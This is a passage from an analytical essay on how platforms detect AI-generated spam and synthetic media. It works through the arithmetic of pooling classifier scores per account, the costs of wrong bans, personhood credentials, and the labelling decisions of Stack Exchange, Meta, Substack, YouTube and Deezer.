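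The most serious weakness of a cap on each account is that it does little when new accounts are cheap. Each of the 100 mass posters could get back to 400 uploads a day by running 40 accounts. If an account costs a dollar and lasts 30 days, it can post 300 clips under a cap of ten, which adds a third of a cent to the cost of each clip. A clip that costs half a cent to generate and earns two cents is still profitable. A cap of two a day would raise the added cost to 1.7 cents and make the clips unprofitable, but it would also block many more ordinary users. Closing the spam accounts after five days would add two cents a clip with the cap still at ten.

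## Judging accounts instead of posts

To close a spam account after five days, a platform has to recognize it by then. It can use the account's behavior, the sum of several weak classifier scores, or both.

### What an account gives away

Somebody who runs 40 accounts to get around an upload cap leaves traces on each one. The platform knows how old each account is, how often and at what times it posts, which phone or browser it uses, and which bank account collects its advertising income. Forty accounts that opened in the same week, pay into one bank account and post within seconds of each other almost certainly have one owner. An identity check adds another trace, such as a phone number or an official document.

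Better generators make synthetic media more convincing, but they do little to hide an account's age or the phones and payment details that link it to other accounts. To hide these, the operator has to buy old accounts, extra phones and separate payment details, and pay for them again with every new account.

Shared wording has held up less well as a sign of coordination. Investigators used to find networks by looking for accounts that posted the same sentences. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates Telegram discussions to test detection methods, notes that a language model can now give every account its own paraphrase or translation. It also cites work in which older bot detectors lost accuracy on a simulated network of AI-run accounts. Newer systems look for similar structure instead of identical words. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes one, FraudSquad,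 which searches for fake reviewers whose posts coincide in time and resemble each other in style.

Many networks of coordinated accounts are still crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in Japanese-language discussion on X and found that X had already suspended 97% of them. The suspended accounts were newer than the ones that remained and posted on more rigid schedules. The study doesn't show which signals X used, and a careful operator could imitate the remaining accounts by buying older accounts and posting at irregular times.

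Behavioral signals also produce false positives. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) searched a network of AI agents for "puppets" that secretly shared an operator. It flagged any account that met one of four conditions:

- more than 847 posts in three months
- three or more posts in a row, less than a second apart
- near-identical text
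- posting to the same thread within five seconds of more than ten other accounts

The rule flagged 115,232 of 174,458 accounts, and a manual check of 200 found that 94% of the flags were right. With 6% of flags wrong, the rule flagged at least a tenth of the accounts that weren't puppets. On a platform where one account in 200 was a puppet, the same error rate would leave fewer than 5% of flags correct.

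### Adding up weak scores

A platform can also total the classifier's scores for everything an account has posted. Take a classifier that catches 40% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other posts. On single posts, at the base rate of 0.5%, its precision was 17%, too low even for a label. Now suppose that a spam account posts 20 clips, all of them targets, and an honest account posts 20 genuine ones. The chance that an account with n posts collects at least k flags is

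P(k or more) = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where q is 40% for the spam account and 1% for the honest one, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i posts out of n.

If the platform acted on a single flag, it would catch nearly every spam account but also 18% of honest ones. If it waited for three flags, it would still catch 99.6% of spam accounts and only 0.1% of honest ones.

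Among a million accounts, 5,000 of them spam, the three-flag rule catches 4,982 spam accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, a precision of 83%. Nearly all the honest accounts it catches have exactly three flags, and at that count they outnumber spam accounts by about 15 to 1. Requiring a fourth flag cuts the number of honest accounts caught to 42 and misses only 62 more spam accounts, which raises precision to 99%.

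An account's behavior can update the odds in the same way. After the tornado clip scored 0.93, the odds were still about 15 to 1 against it being a target. Suppose the uploader posts eyewitness videos from a different continent every hour, and that this habit is 100 times as common among accounts that post targets as among others. Multiplying by 100 makes the odds 100 to 15 in favor, or about 87%. This works only if the score and the habit are unrelated among honest accounts. A small news agency that reposts compressed footage from all over the world might have the same habit and also get high scores because of the compression.

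### People who trip the detector again and again

The figures for three and four flags assume that errors are independent, but a photographer whose phone sharpens every picture may have every picture flagged. The table compares three ways an average error rate of 1% could be spread across honest accounts. Each cell gives the number of honest accounts wrongly caught out of 995,000, followed by the precision.

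| How often the classifier flags genuine posts | One flag | Three flags | Four flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 181,000; 3% | 1,000; 83% | 42; 99% |
| 5.5% for one person in ten, 0.5% for the rest | 153,000; 3% | 9,500; 34% | 2,200; 69% |
| 50% for one person in 50, never for the rest | 19,900; 20% | 19,900; 20% | 19,900; 20% |

Waiting for more posts helps in the middle row. If the platform waits for 100 posts and requires 20 flags, people whose posts are wrongly flagged 5.5% of the time will almost never reach that number. In the last row, waiting for more posts only makes the platform more confident in a wrong judgment.

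Isley and colleagues' study of admissions essays shows how much real errors cluster on the same people. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays written before ChatGPT, depending on the year, but 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one of their five essays flagged. At its loosest setting, it flagged 1.0% to 1.6% of these essays and at least one essay from 4.7% to 6.8% of applicants.

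These errors clustered only slightly. If errors at a 1.6% rate had fallen at random, 7.7% of applicants would have had a flag. The actual figure was 6.8%, which means that a few people had more than one. At most about a fifth of the wrongly flagged applicants had a second flagged essay, so requiring two flags would have cut the share of applicants wrongly flagged from 6.8% to about 1.4% or less.

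Applicants who used AI for one essay tended to use it for others. In 2025, GPTZero's strict setting flagged 29% of essays and at least one essay from 56% of applicants. If the flagged essays had been spread randomly, about 82% of applicants would have had at least one. Counting each applicant's flags therefore helps to separate AI users from honest writers who were flagged by mistake.

Five essays on different topics are a fairly mild test of whether errors repeat, because a social media account may post the same kind of picture from the same phone every day. Complaints to 404 Media from Pinterest users about repeated "AI modified" tags suggest that errors there recur for the same people. Missed detections can cluster by account too. A detection rate of 40% might mean that the classifier catches 80% of clips from one generator and none from another. If half the spam accounts use only the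 first generator and half use only the second, waiting for more posts will never catch more than half of the accounts.

A platform can estimate its account-level error rate by running the classifier on 20 old posts from each of several thousand accounts and counting the accounts that would have reached four flags. If none of 3,000 accounts does, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, whatever the pattern of errors.

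### AI personas on Instagram and Spotify

Some platforms now judge whether the person an account presents is real, a decision they need to make only once per account. Android Central's *Is it AI?* reports that on August 31, 2026, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of accounts that feature an AI-generated person but don't carry the label. People who merely use AI tools in their work don't need it. According to Net Influencer, a profile that adds the label voluntarily keeps its normal distribution, while an AI-generated profile without the label can drop out of recommendations in places like Reels and Explore until its owner adds it or wins an appeal.

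On December 2, Instagram extended the approach to individual posts. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that accounts that repeatedly post realistic AI content without a label may also face restrictions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, adds that the rule also covers Facebook and that repeat offenders will stop appearing in recommendations. Penalizing accounts for repeated violations is a form of pooling, so the main danger is errors that repeatedly affect the same person. Instagram concedes that its systems will make mistakes, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives.

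An honest photographer caught by the rule can get back into recommendations either by appealing or by falsely declaring that the pictures are AI-generated. The false declaration may well be quicker. Profile owners check their eligibility through the Account Status tool, which a study of pole-dancing creators, reported by LSE, described as "merely performative".

Spotify introduced an "AI Persona" badge in mid-September 2026. Spotify says its reviewers look for artist profiles whose name and imagery seem to represent a photorealistic AI-generated person, starting with artists above a certain audience size. Artists can add the badge themselves, and they can appeal one that a reviewer adds. The badge doesn't depend on how the music was made, so a real singer who generates every track with AI doesn't get one.

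Spotify marks human artists with a separate badge, "Verified by Spotify". According to ArcaMax, concert dates, merchandise, linked social accounts and returning listeners can help an artist qualify. Improvements in music generation don't enable an artificial artist to play concerts, but many human musicians don't play them either, so a missing badge is weak evidence that an artist is artificial.

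Instagram and Spotify give operators of AI personas opposite incentives. On Instagram, declaring a persona protects its reach. Spotify by default excludes all AI personas, even declared ones, from its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, so an operator has more to gain by not declaring a persona and hoping that reviewers miss it. Spotify therefore depends more on its reviewers' accuracy. But one review covers an artist's whole catalog, which makes careful human judgment more practical than it would be for every track.

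### Finding networks

Spammers can keep adjusting their videos until they fall below a platform's threshold, according to Search Engine Journal. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that a major video platform uses to find and terminate whole clusters of accounts. According to Semrush, the system links accounts through shared infrastructure, publishing habits, similar templates and traces of AI generation. Google reports that the platform later overturned fewer than 1% of the system's actions and that checking a cluster took 32% less time than with human review. As with other appeals, the overturn rate is only a lower bound on the error rate.

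TikTok announced a similar effort in July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* reports that the company would test better detection of accounts devoted to AI spam about politics and current events, financial advice, and medicine. TikTok had already removed 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of the year. It hasn't explained how it will define a spam account or what it will do with those accounts.

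AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* found that accounts automating the creation and posting of AI content left half of their AI posts unlabelled. It also estimated that TikTok labels less than 1.38% of AI content. If some of these accounts label only part of what they post, the platform could use their labelled videos as evidence about the others, without a classifier.

Reports on political influence networks also support judging accounts by their behavior rather than their content. In May 2024, Meta reported removing 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts that it linked to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm. The network had posted comments, probably written by AI, under the pages of news organizations and public figures. The same week, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts the firm used to generate text. At the end of that year, Meta said AI had not hampered its investigations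 because they focus on what accounts do rather than how they make their posts. These reports can't show how many networks the companies missed.

### Proving that there is a person

A platform could also require each account to prove that a different person runs it. PPC Land (2026) reports that Reddit adopted a limited version of this in March. Reddit already removed about 100,000 bot accounts a day, and it now asks some suspicious accounts to show that a person is present. Posting speed, for example, can prompt a check, according to Biometric Update. Reddit decided against a sitewide rule on AI-written text and lets individual communities set their own.

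The checks differ in what they prove. A passkey, which unlocks an account through a fingerprint or a tap on a device, suggests that a human did something physical, but one person could use the same passkey for many accounts. World ID, a service from Tools for Humanity, scans people's eyes to establish that each is a different person. Reddit considers government documents the least private option and wants them only where the law requires them. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, promises in Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* that no method will reveal a user's identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to the company doing the check.

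In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a general version called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each eligible person at most one credential. In a typical design, the credential uses a secret key stored on the person's phone. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the key with the site's name to produce a pseudonym, and proves mathematically that the key belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one. The same key always produces the same pseudonym on the same site, so a second account would be obvious. It produces a different pseudonym on each other site, and sites can't link a person's pseudonyms even by sharing their records.

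Adler and colleagues argue that this approach would keep working as AI improves because a program can't turn up at an office in person and, as far as anyone knows, can't break the underlying cryptography. The second reason may not always hold, since AI systems found real weaknesses in some cryptographic schemes in 2026, though a designer could replace a broken scheme.

The first objection is about privacy. Cryptography can keep an issuer from tracking people across the internet, but users have to trust that companies implement it correctly and that governments don't later demand a link to real names. An issuer that can refuse or revoke a credential could also shut someone out of much of public life. Several Reddit users wrote that they would leave if the site required identity documents, whatever the safeguards.

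Exclusion is harder to solve. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification, and others have no suitable phone. Accepting several issuers would let more of these people in, but it would also loosen the limit on accounts, because somebody who qualified with five issuers could hold five credentials.

People can also rent out or sell their credentials. Reports in 2023 described sellers offering World ID credentials for about $30. The credential limit doesn't stop this trade, but it raises the price of an account from the $1 assumed for the clip spammer to about $30. At a profit of 1.5 cents a clip before account costs, the spammer would need 2,000 clips to recover that, or 200 days at ten clips a day. A spammer who loses each account within a month would lose money, but $30 is a small expense for a fraudster who takes $500 from one victim.

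For that reason, identity checks on advertisers reduce fraud without ending it. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that 98% of the ads Australians saw in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity Google had verified. Google also suspended 594,000 advertiser accounts there that year. The 98% covers all ads, so it doesn't show what share of fraudulent ads came from unverified advertisers.

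### The price of a wrong ban

A mistaken ban can cut someone off from years of photographs, a list of customers and the means to complain. In July 2025 the BBC reported that more than 100 people had told it Meta had wrongly banned them. Instagram had accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and others had lost income because they couldn't reach their business pages. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. Two months earlier, Pinterest had admitted that an internal error led it to deactivate accounts. Neither company blamed a synthetic-media detector, so these cases are evidence of the harm mistaken bans do, but not of how often such a detector would cause them.

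People mistaken for bots may not get their accounts back even if they prove they are human. PPC Land quotes a Reddit user who lost an Instagram account after the platform mistook her for a bot. She sent video recordings of herself but didn't get the account back, and she couldn't find a human to appeal to.

Suppose a wrong ban costs an honest person $200, and a correct one prevents 300 more clips that would each do five cents of harm. The benefit of a correct ban, B, is then $15, so bans need a precision of at least 200/215, or 93%, to be worthwhile. If the old account would have lasted 30 days but the spammer returns with a new one after three, a correct ban averts only $1.50 of harm, and the required precision rises above 99%.

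Wrongly taking an account out of recommendations does less harm than wrongly banning it. If removal costs an honest person $5 before an appeal succeeds and prevents 80% of the spam's harm, or $12, it needs a precision of only 29%. The four-flag rule in the middle row of the table has a precision of 69%, which would justify limiting reach but not a ban. If the errors were distributed as in the last row, the rule would justify neither. These amounts are invented, but the gap between the two actions is so wide that a platform should rarely close an account based on pooled scores without a person checking it.

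### New, stolen and ordinary accounts

An account with one post has nothing to pool, but the platform can still pool across linked accounts, treating 40 new accounts with one clip each as a single account with 40 clips. The links add a new source of error. Forty students may share a university's network without knowing each other, and if the platform treats them as one operator, all of them could lose their accounts over a few flags.

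Stolen accounts have the opposite problem, because they have a long history of genuine posts. Suppose a thief posts five fakes from an account that has 200 genuine posts. With the same classifier, the account will collect about four flags in 205 posts, while an account with 205 genuine posts averages two. The change is easier to see if the platform judges only the last few posts, or if the account suddenly switches phone or country. The platform should lock the account and help its owner back in, since a ban would punish the victim.

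A student who posts one sexual deepfake of a classmate may be using a real name, an account with five years of ordinary posts and a valid personhood credential. If the platform exempts well-established accounts from scanning, it will miss the video, because it can catch it only by judging the post itself.

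## What platforms decided, checked against the calculation

A platform should drop a classifier when the flags it adds to other defenses do more harm than good at every acceptable setting. Outsiders can rarely check this, because platforms seldom publish their error rates. Stack Exchange, which runs Stack Overflow and other question-and-answer sites, published more than most during a dispute with its moderators.

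### Stack Exchange bars detectors

In December 2022, Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Volunteer moderators enforced the ban, and the company let them suspend people for a first offense. On May 29, 2023, the company told them to stop using AI detectors as evidence.

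Stack Exchange (2023) released the text of that policy two months later. In it, the company reported that detectors flagged 32% of the posts it tested from before ChatGPT existed, give or take 6 points. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered the rate to about 12%. In June, Philippe, the head of the community team, described a second test in *GPT on the platform*. It used one detector, hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, on 500 old answers of at least 400 characters. The detector wrongly flagged about one answer in 5.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and one in 13 at 0.9. The rate fell below one in 50, the highest the company would consider, only at a threshold of 0.9975.

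Stack Exchange also had an estimate of the base rate that didn't depend on a detector. Its software saves a draft a few seconds after a writer stops typing, so an answer pasted in from ChatGPT usually leaves few drafts. Many honest writers leave few drafts too, so the method can't identify individual ChatGPT answers, but the ratio of answers with few drafts to answers with many gives a rough total. Philippe estimated about 700 GPT answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers, and 70 to 100 a week by June.

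Those figures imply about 28,000 answers a week. If the Hugging Face detector had scanned all of them at a threshold of 0.9 and caught every GPT answer, which is more than anyone claimed for it, it would have made 700 correct flags and 2,100 wrong ones a week in early 2023, a precision of 25%. By June it would have made at most 100 correct flags and about 2,150 wrong ones a week, a precision of at most 4%. If a wrong suspension does as much harm as a correct one does good, suspending users on the basis of flags requires a precision of at least 50%, so the stopping rule leads to the same conclusion about detectors as the company reached.

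By June, the company's cap of one in 50 would have been too loose. Read as a false-positive rate, it gives a precision of 56% at the early 2023 base rate but 15% at the June rate. Philippe expected the cap to allow about 150 wrong suspensions out of 7,500 in six months, which treats it as the share of suspensions that are wrong. A 2% false-positive rate on every answer would produce about 14,000 wrong flags in the same period.

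Moderators didn't scan every answer. If they had checked only answers that looked suspicious, and GPT had written half of them, a detector that caught 50% of GPT answers and wrongly flagged one human answer in 13 would have had a precision of 87%. The true figure was probably lower, because the bland, fluent prose that makes a moderator suspicious may also raise a detector's score. Stack Exchange measured only false positives, so nobody knows how many GPT answers the detectors caught.

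### The moderators' reply

The moderators went on strike in June. One of them, posting as user162327, replied that Stack Overflow's moderators had not used any automated detector as a primary factor in removing answers, and that most or all had not used one at all. The moderator wrote that it had been obvious since about the second week that the tools were unreliable.

Much of the anger was about the rest of the policy, which ruled out hunches and similarities in the structure of a user's answers as evidence. It accepted only the author's own free admission, which included pasting in an obvious ChatGPT phrase, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting bad answers, which covered the worst cases but not plausible answers that were wrong. Stack Exchange's tests measured the detectors' errors, but not how often a moderator weighing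 several kinds of evidence would be wrong.

Philippe used the number of suspensions to argue that the moderators were making many mistakes. Among people who posted three or more answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks rose from about 0.4% to 6.6% after the company allowed suspensions for using GPT. If each suspended person had posted three GPT answers, the site would have had at least 330 a week, but the estimate from drafts was 100 or fewer. However, moderators could suspend on a first offense, so one GPT answer per person would be enough. That gives 110 a week, close to the draft estimate.

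Stack Exchange worried more about who got suspended. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many GPT suspensions as their share of participation would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. The company blamed detectors that misclassified the English of non-native speakers. A commenter on the policy objected that people in some countries might use GPT more. The company could have tested this by running the detectors on each country's posts from before people used GPT, since any difference between countries in those posts would have to come from the detectors.

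The strike ended on August 7, 2023, with an agreement that let moderators remove an answer on one strong sign of GPT use or several weaker ones. The strike is poor evidence about detectors alone. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) used 14 interviews and 2,070 messages to trace the conflict to years of resentment at decisions the company made without its volunteers, and to a plan to stop publishing copies of the sites' data. The calculation supports the company's rule on detectors but not its wider ban on moderators' judgment, for which the company had no error rates.

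OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier on July 20, 2023, during the strike. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of AI passages in a test set of difficult English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 2.5% of passages were AI-written, as on Stack Overflow in early 2023, only 7% of the classifier's flags would have been correct.

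The answer could be different today. In tests on long English prose, Pangram has caught roughly 97% of AI text and wrongly flagged roughly one human text in 10,000. At those rates, a detector would have correctly flagged 97 answers and wrongly flagged three in a week like those of June 2023. But many Stack Overflow answers are short and full of code, so the company would have to measure these rates on its own archive first.

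### Real photographs marked "Made with AI"

Meta began adding "Made with AI" labels in May 2024, after its Oversight Board recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it. Photographers soon found the label on real pictures. That month, PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* described a test in which PetaPixel staff removed a speck from a photograph. Instagram labelled the picture when they used Photoshop's Generative Fill, but not when they used any of three older tools. It also didn't label the Generative Fill version after they pasted it into a new document, saved it and uploaded it again.

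The pixels were nearly the same every time, so Instagram must have been reading a mark in the file. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* quotes a reply from Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, confirming that the company was "just respecting the file's mark." The mark was accurate, because the photographer had used AI, but Instagram was wrong to treat every marked file as one that viewers needed a warning about.

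Retraining a classifier can't fix that, and there is no threshold to raise. The platform has to read what the mark records or change the label's claim. Some of the inconsistency also came from Adobe's editing software, so Meta could not have corrected it alone. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024) found that of two Adobe AI tools, Generative Fill wrote the name of Adobe's AI model, Firefly, into the file, while Generative Remove did not.

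PetaPixel's copying test works for any disputed label. If the label disappears when someone copies the picture into a new file, the metadata caused it. If the label stays, a classifier or a watermark caused it, since a watermark can survive copying. The platform can tell which by running the watermark reader.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024 but kept labelling the same pictures. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* reports a larger change announced that September: Meta moved the label into the post's menu when AI had only modified the content. The calculation supports this for cosmetic edits, because correctly labelling a retouched photograph prevents almost no harm. The weakness of the change is that it also moves the label on face swaps, since they are modifications too.

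Very few people probably see the label once it is in a menu. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports more than 330 million labelled items on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, with over a trillion views of the label and about 60 million taps or other actions on it, or around six actions per 100,000 views. If even 1% of those items were lightly edited real photographs with a visible label, more than 3.3 million photographs carried a misleading label in that period.

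### New complaints at Meta

In September 2026, users complained again about Instagram's AI labels. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, says that Instagram labelled photographs edited with the background remover in Canva, a design tool, but left some AI-generated pictures unlabelled. The cause was unclear. Instagram might have misread metadata or used too broad a classifier, and the unlabelled pictures may have come from tools that add no mark. Uploading the Canva pictures again without their metadata would show whether the metadata was responsible.

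The question matters more under Meta's December 2 rule, which limits the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content. In April, Meta told users that images needed no label, but the new rule covers them. Harrison Dupré reports that the rule exempts images with minimal edits, so it should not affect most of the photographers who complained in 2024. According to InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026), Instagram will also warn creators at upload when it finds a watermark or another sign of AI, and will begin marking photographs taken with a camera, starting with those taken in the app.

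The warning is an easy improvement, because a photographer who sees it before posting can object before losing any viewers, while an appeal comes after the harm has begun. But the penalty for an error has grown from a label to lost reach, which raised the precision needed from 20% to 33% in the earlier example. Meta hasn't published a precision for either action, so nobody outside the company can say whether the 2026 system agrees with the stopping rule, as the 2024 change does.

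### Readers scan Substack

Substack, which hosts newsletters, lets readers decide whether to scan a post. On the web version, they can select "scan for AI text" from a menu on posts published after 4:30 p.m. on July 21, 2026, and see Pangram's estimate of the percentage that is AI-written (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*). 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'* adds that the result doesn't affect how Substack recommends the post. Writers can turn scanning off before or after they publish, remove scans they believe are wrong, and add a "How I make this" statement about their process.

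Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, doesn't object to AI writing itself, but he argues that readers should know what they are getting and that unlabelled AI text makes them doubt honest writers too. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that Best first met Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, in June, about a month before the partnership launched.

Spero puts Pangram's false-positive rate at about one in 10,000, and independent tests on long English text come close to that. If readers scan 100,000 posts, 10% of them AI-written, and Pangram catches 97% of those, it would flag 9,700 posts correctly and nine wrongly. The feature would then do more good than harm even if each wrong flag did a thousand times as much harm as a correct one did good. Substack hosts mostly long prose, which suits a text detector far better than Stack Overflow's answers did.

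A percentage score is harder to evaluate than a yes-or-no label, because readers may hold even a low score against a writer. On Isley and colleagues' old admissions essays, counting partly AI scores as flags raised Pangram's error rate to around 2%. At that rate, the 100,000 scans would produce 1,800 wrong flags, and the feature would be worthwhile only if a wrong flag did less than about five times as much harm as a correct flag did good. Substack could reduce this problem by hiding scores below some minimum.

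Many of the writers who objected had concerns other than errors. Monica Herbet, one of the Substack writers McPhee quotes, uses AI but supplies the stories, opinions and final judgment. Herbet argued that the presence of AI doesn't prove that no human was involved. Even if Pangram scored Herbet's posts correctly, readers could still draw the wrong conclusion about Herbet's role. The written statement addresses that objection better than any detector could.

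Others did question the accuracy. In *I analyzed all 693 comments on Substack's AI detection post*, helmur counted 27 people who had tested a detector themselves, most of whom reported wrong or inconsistent results. One said that changing a colon to a semicolon had moved an essay from mostly AI to 100% human. These reports can't give an error rate for Pangram, because people whose tests went well had less reason to comment, and some commenters had used other detectors. But if ten of the reports were real Pangram errors on human writing, an error rate of one in 10,000 would imply about 100,000 tests, far more than commenters on one post are likely to have run. Substack could measure the rate by scanning a large sample of its posts from before 2020.

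Letting writers turn scanning off protects them, but it leaves more AI text undetected for readers. If 60% of people who post AI text disable scanning, the tool catches about 39% of AI posts instead of 97%, which is still worthwhile at such a low error rate. Honest writers may suffer more from what readers infer when scanning is off. Suppose 2% of human writers also disable it on principle, and readers can tell. If 10% of posts are AI-written, 23% of the unscanned posts would be human work, and readers might suspect all of them.

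The stopping rule agrees with Substack's decision for long English posts. It can't yet say anything about short posts or posts in other languages.

### YouTube labels without a penalty

In May 2026, YouTube began labelling photorealistic AI videos automatically, without demoting them or cutting creators' pay. It also made the labels easier to see. The Next Web reports that they now appear directly below the player on long videos and over the picture in Shorts. Previously, YouTube displayed them prominently only on videos about sensitive subjects such as health, elections and finance.

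A more visible label should prevent more harm when it is right and cause more harm when it is wrong. If both rise in the same proportion, the precision YouTube needs stays the same, but the greater visibility increases the net benefit of a classifier above that precision and the net harm of one below it.

YouTube also reads C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. In March, two months before the change, about half of Indicator's test posts there carried a label. This situation resembles the earlier example, in which marks left 25,000 targets a day for a classifier that found half of them. With the same costs, the labels remain worthwhile as long as the classifier wrongly flags no more than 0.5% of other uploads.

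Creators can remove most automatic labels, and at the removal rates in the earlier easy-appeals example, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The video detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had error rates far above that. YouTube's system may be much better, because Google has an enormous supply of real and generated videos, but the company hasn't published an error rate.

Keeping labels separate from payment is sensible when the error rate is unknown. A mistaken label loses a creator some viewers' trust and, as the TikTok data suggest, some engagement, but it doesn't take away their income. YouTube already decides who gets paid under its rule on mass-produced videos, which can also exclude some videos featuring AI personas, according to Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. Whether YouTube should label videos at all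 depends on figures that only it has.

### Deezer and music made for bots

When Deezer, a French music service, started detecting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025, it found about 10,000 a day, a tenth of the new music it received. A year later it found about 60,000 a day, or 39%. Deezer began tagging these tracks for listeners in June 2025, and it also keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists.

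Few people choose to listen to AI-generated tracks. In late 2025 they accounted for about 0.5% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent. Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to each track's share of plays, so a fraudster can make money by uploading music and having bots play it. Spreading the plays over thousands of tracks, which AI can generate, keeps any one track from attracting attention. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million this way, using hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

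AI-generated music is easier to detect than AI-generated video because a few services, chiefly Suno and Udio, make most of the AI tracks that people upload. A platform can generate as many tracks as it likes from each service to train a detector, and can collect new examples within days when a service releases a new version.

Those services also leave a trace that is hard to avoid. A music generator builds sound from a compressed representation, using layers that stretch it back to full length. In a 2025 paper, Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer proved that a common type of stretching layer leaves small, regularly spaced peaks in the sound's frequencies. The positions of the peaks depend on the model's design, not its training data, so retraining the same model on different songs won't remove them. A detector that looked only for these peaks was over 99% accurate in several of their tests.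 Detection is also easier because Deezer usually receives music from distributors as clean files, whereas a crisis video may have passed through several phones.

The advantage could disappear if fraudsters alter the audio or switch to a generator the detector wasn't trained on. In an earlier paper, the Deezer team warned that either could defeat a detector it had trained, which was 99.8% accurate in the laboratory.

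The high base rate leaves a lot of room for error. With 60,000 AI tracks and 94,000 others a day, a detector that caught 99% of the AI tracks and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have a precision of 98%. At a base rate of 0.5%, its precision would be 33%. Deezer says it can detect every fully generated track from the main services, but that claim doesn't cover false alarms.

Deezer's own counts limit how high its false alarm rate could have been. In January 2025 the tool flagged a tenth of new music, so it can't have been wrongly flagging much more than a tenth of genuine tracks, even if every flag was a mistake. If the rate was 10% and has not risen since, the true share of AI music in January 2026 would be about 33% instead of 39%, and 83% of the flags would still be correct. That is accurate enough for tagging. It is also accurate enough for excluding tracks from recommendations,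 even if a wrong exclusion does as much harm as a correct one does good.

High precision doesn't help musicians whose tracks are wrongly flagged. Even a 1% false-positive rate would mislabel about 940 genuine tracks a day, so Deezer still needs a cap on errors and an appeals process that lets artists show how they made a recording.

Deezer withholds royalties only for fraudulent plays, so AI music with real listeners still earns money. Evidence of fake listening, such as accounts that stream around the clock, identifies fraud whether a person or a machine made the song. The AI detector mainly helps investigators decide where to look. If Deezer instead stopped paying for all AI tracks, at least 15% of the streams it refused to pay for would be genuine, by its own figures.

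### The decisions compared

| Decision | Target and action | Known error rates | Substitute available | What happened | Does the stopping rule agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, 2023 | AI-written answers; removal and suspension | 32% of old posts wrongly flagged, 12% when detectors had to agree; misses unknown | Rules on low quality, other evidence of GPT use | Company barred detectors; moderators went on strike and regained the use of other evidence | Yes for detectors; no data on moderators' judgment |
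| Meta, 2024 | Misleading AI media; visible label | No rate; tests showed that accurate marks caused wrong labels | Reading what kind of edit the mark records | Label moved to the menu for edited content | Yes |
| Meta, 2026 | Undisclosed realistic AI content; label and reduced reach | None published | Marks, warnings at upload | Complaints in September, stricter penalty in December | Can't be judged |
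| Substack, 2026 | AI text that readers take for human work; score on request | About 1 in 10,000, higher if partial scores count | Writers' own statements | Scanning continues; writers can opt out | Yes for long English posts |
| YouTube, 2026 | Realistic AI video; label only | None published | Disclosure, C2PA, SynthID | Labels continue without demotion or loss of payment | Can't be judged, though the mild action limits the harm |
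| Deezer, 2025–26 | Fully AI-generated music; tag and no recommendations | Over 99% accuracy in the laboratory; no false-positive rate for live uploads | Detection of fake listening | Tagging continues; fraudulent plays earn nothing | Yes, even with pessimistic error rates |

One audit of YouTube's labels and those from Meta's current system would supply most of the missing data. Reviewers would check a random sample of labels that came from the classifier alone, without marks or disclosures. Four hundred labels from each company would be enough to tell whether precision is closer to 20% or 80%. The reviewers would need the original files or evidence from the creators as well as the clips.

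## Withdrawing a classifier and knowing when to restore it

A platform may conclude from faulty estimates that a classifier does more harm than good. It can limit the damage from such a mistake by withdrawing the classifier in stages and testing each stage first on a random share of traffic. If harm rises in that share but not elsewhere, the platform can reverse the change before it reaches most users.

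### Scoring without acting

In the first stage, the classifier still scores every upload, but the platform ignores a random 1,000 of its flags and has reviewers judge those posts. The platform should exclude suspected sexual deepfakes and fraud from this test, because ignoring those flags would harm victims.

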